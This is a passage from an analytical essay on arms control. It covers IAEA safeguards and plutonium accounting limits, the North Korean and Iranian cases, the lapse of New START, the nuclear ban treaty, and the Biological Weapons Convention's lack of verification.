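| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

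The times in the third column assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Cochran points out that the one-month goal is longer than a well-prepared state would need. It is also too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff would struggle even to get a report through the board to the Security Council in that time.

The quantities are disputed too. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that they are not the minimum needed for a bomb and that the U.S. Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

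Measurement error is a bigger problem at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and extract plutonium from it. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to reveal:

E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here σ is the relative uncertainty of the measurements and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645. The alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero to keep false alarms down to 5%, and a real loss has to exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations to set off the alarm 95% of the time.

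Suppose a plant handles 7,200 kg of plutonium a year, measures it to within 1%, and takes inventory once a year. One standard deviation is then 72 kg, and E is 3.29 × 72, or about 237 kg. That is roughly 30 significant quantities. The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller losses:

| Plutonium missing over the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
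| 118 kg | 50% |
| 237 kg | 95% |

So if one bomb's worth went missing, the annual accounts would raise the alarm hardly more often than if nothing had.

More frequent accounting helps. If the plant balanced its accounts every month, only 600 kg would pass through in each period, and E would fall to about 20 kg. With weekly accounts it would be below 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). Operators therefore estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, and those estimates are less precise. One such system at Rokkasho in Japan had an uncertainty of 6%. Frequent accounts are also better at revealing a sudden loss than small losses spread over a year.

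For these reasons the IAEA doesn't rely on accounting records alone. Seals, cameras and random inspections at short notice make it harder to remove material even when the records wouldn't show the loss. But cameras can't cover every pipe and valve in a reprocessing plant, and companies guard their designs. When inspectors came to Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004, they found large parts of it behind walls and coverings, and Brazil and the IAEA didn't agree on access until later that year. Brazil was protecting commercial secrets, but this hindered inspectors about as much as protecting military secrets would have.

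Kuperman and colleagues collected cases in which nuclear material accounting failed. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium stuck to the inside of sealed work cabinets, and by 1994 the operator could not account for about 69 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open. It refused until an advocacy group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million and reduced the unaccounted-for plutonium to less than 10 kg by late 1996. At Sellafield in England, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium for eight months before anyone noticed. The company's accounting staff noticed before its safety staff did, but the European inspectors responsible for the plant missed the leak.

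As far as anyone knows, the plutonium in both cases never left the site. Although the cases are therefore weak evidence that states divert material from inspected plants, they strongly suggest that inspectors could not have ruled out diversion within a month. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that countries should not build more such plants until the accounting improves. Like the UAE's promise not to enrich, this would restrict a technology where supervision is too weak.

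The Rokkasho plant, which critics cite most often, has yet to open. Its owner has postponed its completion 27 times, and the local governor expects another delay, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) puts its output at 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by fiscal 2030. At that output, with 1% measurement uncertainty, annual accounts would reliably reveal only losses above about 105 kg.

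### What India and Iraq taught the system

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both for peaceful use. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate that treaty. The exporting countries responded by drawing up a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on voluntary rules for sensitive exports.

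Robichaud thinks these controls held up surprisingly well, even against the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. That seems generous, because the network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but they could not stop a determined buyer from getting one. In 2008 the supplier countries also exempted India from their main condition for nuclear trade, although they had formed their group in response to India's nuclear test.

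Iraq exposed a different gap. Under a basic safeguards agreement, inspectors mostly checked what the state had chosen to show them. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. UN teams uncovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol so that inspectors could also look for undeclared activity.

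Each state decides whether to accept the protocol, and accepting it does not ensure that the IAEA can vouch for all of the state's nuclear material. The IAEA counted 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Lyman reports that the agency's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every secret site.

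A state that earns the wider conclusion may get fewer checks at its declared plants. The reasoning is that diverted material would have to go to a secret facility, which the agency would find. This saves money and rewards openness, but the agency's judgement that no declared material has been diverted then depends partly on its judgement that the state has no secret facilities, and both are uncertain.

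### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

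Inspectors had done their job in this case more than a decade before the first test, but nobody found a lasting response. The NPT allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Unlike the UAE's agreement with the United States, the treaty has no provision for taking back what the member acquired.

### Iran

Negotiators in 2015 tried to limit Iran's programme enough that inspectors would have time to detect an attempt to make weapons material. In 2012, outside analysts had estimated that Iran would need two to four months to make a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium at its largest plant. Inspectors were visiting about every two weeks, so they would probably have noticed in time. But a study cited by Kuperman and colleagues calculated that Iran could do it in two weeks with twelve times as many centrifuges.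 The Obama administration estimated that the 2015 caps on enrichment level, stockpile and number of centrifuges lengthened the time needed to about a year.

The inspections went beyond the enrichment plants. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. The IAEA would also monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20, so a secret plant would have needed its own secret supplies of both. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspicious site, a procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. Critics said this was long enough to clean up small-scale work. Supporters replied correctly that traces of uranium are very hard to remove, but weapons research that uses no uranium would leave no such traces. The critics' better argument was that the main caps expired after 15 years or less, after which Iran could legally have built a large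 enrichment industry.

When the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it started enriching uranium to 60%. Inspectors saw Iran break the limits because it did so openly. The deal's verification worked while the deal lasted, but its limits depended on a political exchange that one American president could end.

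After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran passed a law that put conditions on its cooperation with the IAEA. The U.S. government called these conditions "undue" in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the agency's board. In September, Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 deal to restore the earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the June attacks had not touched, including Bushehr, according to the IAEA (2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were again among the targets (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

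Inspectors still have no access to the Iranian sites bombed in 2025. The IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency can no longer establish the material's amount, form or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The estimate is equivalent to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi said in March that the agency believed a significant amount of the uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

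Renewed access would not solve the problem at once, because an audit needs a reliable starting inventory. If the containers of uranium are intact, inspectors can count and weigh them. If the bombing broke some of them, the agency may face a dispute like the one at Tokai, with no easy way to tell whether missing uranium is under the rubble of a collapsed tunnel or in another building. Losing one container in ten could mean losing a significant quantity.

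### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. A secret study behind his warning had named eight countries that might acquire them within a decade, and that list proved more accurate than his figure. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) built weapons, though not all within the decade, and South Africa later dismantled its six. The other four were Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, none of which built any.

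Alliances fit this pattern well. Australia, Japan and West Germany all had American protection, while none of the four that built weapons had a nuclear ally it could rely on. Sweden is the exception, a neutral country that gave up its programme anyway. NPT membership seems to fit just as well, since the four that abstained joined and the four that built weapons did so outside the treaty, but it may reflect the decision more than it caused it. A government that had already decided against the bomb lost little by joining. Robichaud argues that a shared norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered most, but such a norm is hard to separate from the alliances, costs and threats that made it easy to follow.

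The behaviour of states that cheated is better evidence for safeguards. No state is known to have built a bomb from material it secretly took from an inspected plant. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all did important work at sites they had not declared. Building a second, hidden programme takes longer and costs more, and it gives foreign intelligence services something to find. Israel destroyed Syria's undeclared reactor in an air strike in 2007. But Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards in 1981, so it evidently did not consider inspection enough.

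Alliances, cost and pressure probably explain most decisions not to build the bomb, and safeguards helped other countries trust those decisions. In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each ran a nuclear programme that worried the other. Their new civilian governments had already begun to give up the rivalry before they set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

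## What did limits on nuclear arsenals achieve, and why are they lapsing?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the largest nuclear arsenals in place. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would disarm, so for half a century they negotiated over how many long-range weapons each could keep. President Lyndon Johnson made the case for limits in a secret letter to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in January 1967. If each side kept answering the other's build-up, he wrote, both would incur "colossal costs" without making their people much safer. In *No Losers*, the nuclear policy scholar George Perkovich dates the start of arms limitation to that letter.

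### From launchers to warheads

SALT I limited only launchers, which satellites could count. But one missile can carry several warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union could add warheads without breaking the limit. Later treaties gradually moved to limiting warheads, which satellites cannot see, so those treaties needed inspectors.

| Treaty | Limit on each side | Checks | What became of it |
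|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Satellites and other national intelligence | Never entered into force; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections, with monitors at a missile plant | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
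| START I (1991) | 6,000 counted warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Data exchanges, inspections, monitors at missile plants | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 | None of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Data exchanges, notifications, 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

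New START also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. This made it harder to keep empty launchers in reserve and load them quickly.

Twice a year, each government told the other the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons. It also sent notifications when they moved. A missile leaving a factory, for example, required one within 48 hours, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Inspectors then checked samples of what the other side had declared. At a missile base, they could pick one missile and count its warheads, although the hosts could cover each warhead to hide its design. START I had been cruder, since it assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

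Ten of the 18 yearly inspections could go to bases with deployed weapons. Suppose a country with 400 missiles secretly put one extra warhead on every tenth missile, and inspectors checked one randomly chosen missile on each of those ten visits. They would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation in the first year, and 96% within three years. The country would have gained 40 warheads, less than 3% of the limit. If it cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the inspectors would probably miss it for years. But four extra warheads would hardly matter under so high a limit, so these modest inspections were good enough.

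The treaty had large gaps. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although the Federation of American Scientists estimates in *The Aftermath* that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers. It did not cover warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. Still, both countries met the main limits by the February 2018 deadline.

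### How much did the treaties reduce?

The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet one at about 40,000. Perkovich puts the American and Russian stockpiles at roughly 4,000 each today, so their combined total has fallen by nearly 90%. More than 12,000 warheads remain worldwide, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

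The treaties account for only part of the reduction in nuclear stockpiles, and the end of the Cold War probably did more than any of them. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, five years before SALT I, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. None of the treaties in the table required either country to destroy any warheads, since they applied to missiles, bombers and the warheads loaded on them.

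The limits made the reductions harder to reverse and let each government know what forces it faced. FAS notes that both countries planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. Without that assurance, military planners tend to prepare for the worst case.

### Care that needed no cap

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. It limited no weapons and required no verification, so each side risked little by accepting it. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, the White House used it to tell Moscow why American carrier planes had taken off in the Mediterranean. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) groups the hotline with later agreements to reduce the danger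 of accidental war.

Locks dealt with the danger that someone might use a weapon without orders. Around 1960, American nuclear bombs in Europe sat on allied aircraft under light guard. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for them in 1962, so that crews would need a code from higher command to arm a bomb. Some officers disliked the locks because a lost code could block an authorised launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The air force denied this.

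The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left nuclear weapons in four new countries and poorly guarded bomb material at many sites. The United States paid to dismantle missiles and secure storage sites under a programme sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia by 1996. Russia also diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold it as fuel for American power plants. At 90% enrichment, that is 18,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities. This unusually good result depended on a Russian government that was short of money and wanted American help. Russia ended most of the joint security work in 2014, the year it annexed Crimea.

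The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. Under its "stockpile stewardship" programme, scientists take sample warheads apart and run computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check whether the weapons still work. The directors of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether a test explosion is necessary. This is "stewardship" in the narrower sense, in which the owner looks after its own weapons and answers to no outside inspector.

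The programme made it easier for American leaders to accept a halt to testing. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force, but all its signatories comply with it, according to *30 years later* (2026) by the physicians' group IPPNW. Disarmament campaigners object that the same programme lets a government keep its arsenal indefinitely. Both points seem right. The weapons laboratories found the halt acceptable largely because it did not threaten the weapons.

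### Deterrence or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Defenders of the nuclear order credit the fear of retaliation. Many of them also credit arms control, which reduced the pressure to strike first by making each side's forces more predictable. Perkovich argues that the treaties stabilised the competition between East and West. Sceptics think the world was lucky, and point to cases like these:

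- In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.
- In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba considered firing a nuclear torpedo while American ships dropped practice depth charges around it. He was out of contact with Moscow. Another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly talked him out of it.
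- In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm without being sure that it was one.

Each case can also be read as evidence that safeguards work, because the switch worked and so did the judgement of trained officers. We can't know how close these events came to disaster without knowing what would have happened if those safeguards had failed. If Petrov had passed on the warning, for example, his superiors might have dismissed it too.

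The absence of nuclear war doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the chance of nuclear war had been the same every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year. But it is only twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1% as under 1%, and those risks imply very different prospects for the next century. The real risk also varied from year to year, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995. Survival may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because a large enough war would have left few people alive to study the record.

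Even if historians could establish that the risk of nuclear war was low, they would still have to explain why. Deterrence, alliances, treaties and fear of nuclear war were all present during the same decades. The world also avoided nuclear war for 23 years after 1949 before there was any limit on the superpowers' arsenals, as well as during the 54 years when a limit was in place.

The near-accidents make the lowest estimates of risk hard to believe. They are a better argument for hotlines and locks than for limits on numbers, because a false alarm like Petrov's could have started a war even if both arsenals had been much smaller. The clearer benefit of limits is that a war fought with fewer weapons would probably kill fewer people.

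### The ban treaty

Critics of nuclear deterrence go further, arguing from the same history that a country that keeps nuclear weapons forever will eventually use one, because people and machines sometimes fail. "There is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability," said Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN).

Their alternative is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021. It bans members from developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another country's. Its 75 parties and 26 further signatories make up a majority of the world's countries. They include South Africa and Kazakhstan, which both once had nuclear weapons on their soil.

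None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Neither have South Korea, Australia, Japan or the members of NATO, which rely on American nuclear protection, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to give up its weapons while its rivals kept theirs. The treaty also leaves verifying disarmament to an authority that its members would choose later, which is a serious weakness because a ban requires better detection than a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

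Supporters reply that the treaty is meant to work more slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful to own and pressuring the allies that depend on them. The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration condemning "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Members also agreed on a way to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

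There is little sign so far that the pressure works on the nine nuclear-armed states. They spent 19% more on nuclear weapons in 2025 than in the year before, according to ICAN's own *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*. Most of the treaty's members had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the ban has changed little about what countries do. Five years is a short time in which to change attitudes, but the ban's supporters have yet to explain what would make the first nuclear-armed state join.

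### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped long before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023, President Putin "suspended" Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data but promised to respect the numerical limits.

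The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) reports that American officials could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2024. They thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year, but they had seen no large violation. Left with only satellites and other intelligence, the United States could therefore rule out a rapid build-up but could no longer confirm the exact count.

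The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and Presidents Biden and Putin used it in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States made no formal reply. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. A week later, Russian officials said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

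Americans disagreed about whether to accept Putin's offer, mostly because of China. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China might have over 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026), opponents of an extension said that the United States might need more deployed warheads to deter Russia and China together. Supporters answered that China would need years to build up, whereas Russia could add warheads quickly, so the limits would give the United States time to deal with China. The supporters seem to have had the better case for a one-year extension, because the offer didn't stop the United States from preparing to load more warheads later. Over a longer period, the opponents' worry is harder to dismiss. Yet Perkovich points out that advocates of a larger American force offer no plausible way to keep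 Russia and China from matching it.

Bringing China into a treaty would solve part of the problem, but China refuses on the grounds that it has far fewer nuclear weapons than either Washington or Moscow. In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

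FAS estimates that the United States and Russia could each nearly double their deployed warheads by loading their missiles and bombers to the maximum, though it considers that highly unlikely. Loading the bombers would take days or weeks, the submarines many months, and some land-based missiles years. According to Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained in July 2026 that the United States had confirmed it was ready to use this spare capacity. He acknowledged that the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads. China is already expanding its arsenal, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its own, as Perry World House notes.

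### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's members meet every five years to review the treaty. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

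Even with agreement on that sentence, the conference would have produced little of a disarmament plan. By the fourth draft, negotiators had removed criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START and a passage on never using nuclear weapons first, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the five recognised nuclear powers, which it says resisted serious discussion of disarmament.

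A third failure may not be as "disastrous" as the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, said. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed to agree on a final document, and the treaty's obligations and inspections continue regardless. But countries without nuclear weapons now have less reason to believe the promise of disarmament.

### A failure of stewardship, or of political will?

New START was mostly a restriction, with some features of stewardship, such as regular inspections and a joint commission that met at least twice a year to settle problems. Those features ended first, and Russia roughly kept to the limits for three years after it stopped cooperating with the checks, presumably because it didn't want an arms race either.

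The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear arms during serious conflicts, which counters an old criticism that rivals can agree on arms control only when they get along well enough not to need it. They signed SALT I in May 1972, weeks after American forces mined the harbour of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Both governments kept nuclear talks largely separate from their other disputes. Russia now refuses to separate them, and in 2024 China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. American behaviour has also made agreements harder. Perkovich observes that the United States withdrew from both the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the Iran deal while the other side was complying.

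So the limits lapsed for lack of political will, but this is only a partial defense of them. Supervision that stops when relations break down is missing when the danger is greatest. A ban depends even more on political will, since it does nothing about existing arsenals until their owners agree to it. Locks and warhead maintenance have lasted better because each country benefits from its own precautions, whatever its rivals do.

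FAS doubts that Russia, China or the United States will admit one another's inspectors soon. It suggests an agreement to count each other's missile launchers and bombers by satellite. Such an agreement could probably survive worse relations than New START did, but it would leave the number of warheads on each missile unchecked, as SALT I did in 1972.

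## What did banning biological and chemical weapons achieve?

Governments have banned biological and chemical weapons for everyone, but the nuclear powers have never accepted such a ban on their own nuclear arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate. The inspectorate has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, but members have cheated on both treaties.

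### A ban defined by purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological and chemical weapons in war. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because talks covering both kinds were making no progress. The United States had run a biological weapons programme since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

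Nixon's advisers had told him that biological weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little to the nuclear deterrent. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. So Nixon gave up weapons his armed forces did not badly want. Even so, a Senate committee learned in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against his orders.

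The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to make, obtain or keep germs or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the kind and the amount. The treaty does not list forbidden microbes. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. Article X gives members a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear power.

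This definition has remained useful. Genetic engineering arrived soon after the treaty, and the ban covered the new organisms without an amendment, though nobody could have listed them in 1972. But a violation depends on what somebody intends. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, whereas an inspector in a microbiology laboratory would have to judge why the staff were growing a microbe. The word "protective" makes that judgement harder, because defence scientists study how an attack might work.

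A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Since 1987 members have also exchanged annual reports on facilities such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not file them and nobody checks them. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the treaty in effect "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

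### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. Around 1973 its leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme, which dated from the 1920s. They set up a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, Biopreparat, to do much of the work alongside military institutes. Prominent biologists had persuaded the leadership that the new genetics had military promise, and some officials assumed that the Americans had hidden their own programme rather than ended it. By the 1980s the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and was the largest of its kind in history.

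In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States raised its suspicions in March 1980, during the first BWC review conference, but could not prove them.

The cover story lasted more than a decade. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the meat explanation, and several American scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. The American government had meanwhile weakened its credibility. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in South-East Asia, citing a "yellow rain" that Meselson and others later identified as bee droppings. Other countries had no neutral body to tell them that this accusation was probably false, while the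 one the Soviet doctors were disputing was true.

Defectors settled the question of whether the Soviet biological programme was offensive. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private the next year. In January 1991 their specialists toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had removed evidence and gave false explanations, and the specialists left convinced that the programme was offensive, but without proof. A Soviet team then visited former American weapons sites. One of its members, Kanatjan Alibekov, concluded that the American programme really had ended, and he defected in 1992.

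That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered an end to the offensive work. Meselson, who had once believed the cover story, went to Sverdlovsk with a team of researchers. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. The team mapped the victims' locations and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and contaminated meat would not have produced this downwind pattern.

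Yeltsin's admission came nineteen years after the decision to expand the programme. The treaty made nobody responsible for uncovering violations, and this one came to light through an accident, two defectors and two persistent pathologists. The disclosure is still incomplete. Russia agreed in September 1992 to let American and British teams visit its sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them.

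### Why the inspection plan collapsed

After the Soviet revelations, BWC members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By early 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would declare certain sites, including biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random and could investigate suspected violations.

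On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not fix it. It argued that the visits would put defence and business secrets at risk without making the treaty verifiable. Drug companies had lobbied against routine visits because an inspector who saw how a firm grew its cells might learn its most valuable secret. Georgetown Security Studies Review gives similar reasons why governments are still reluctant to admit inspectors: weapons work can look like legitimate research, the technology is often proprietary, and staff can clean a laboratory quickly.

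We can see the problem of ambiguous evidence with invented numbers. Suppose governments declare 1,000 sites, two of which hide weapons work. If inspectors correctly suspect one of those two but wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent sites, they raise about 50 false alarms and one true one. If they wrongly suspected only 0.5%, they would still raise about five false alarms for each true one. A careful cheat could also keep its weapons work out of the declared sites.

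Supporters of the protocol replied that inspectors did not need to be certain. A government hiding a programme the size of the Soviet one would have to keep thousands of people and many buildings consistent with its declarations for years. The 1991 visits support both arguments. Experts recognised a weapons programme despite the deception, but their impressions would not have persuaded a sceptical government.

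Iraq is better evidence that inspections can work. For four years after the 1991 Gulf War, it denied having made biological weapons. UN inspectors found that it had imported far more of certain laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological agents. It admitted filling weapons with them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. But these inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and the protocol would have given its inspectors much weaker ones.

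The United States was therefore right that the protocol could not provide certainty, but it compared the protocol with perfect verification when the alternative was no verification. It proposed national measures instead, such as criminal laws against biological weapons. The United States also had a conflict of interest, because inspectors might have asked about secret biodefence projects that it considered legal but had left out of its annual reports. *The New York Times* revealed these projects in September 2001.

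Other governments could not carry on alone because the negotiating group worked by consensus. Several delegations wanted to continue, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), a meeting report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, but the talks stopped.

### The current attempt

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group had 60 days of negotiation over four years to cover seven topics, including verification, scientific developments and international cooperation. It too works by consensus. It was supposed to finish in December 2025 but ran out of time after agreeing on about half of its draft report. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how the members' annual meeting that month lasted a single day because Russia raised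 procedural objections.

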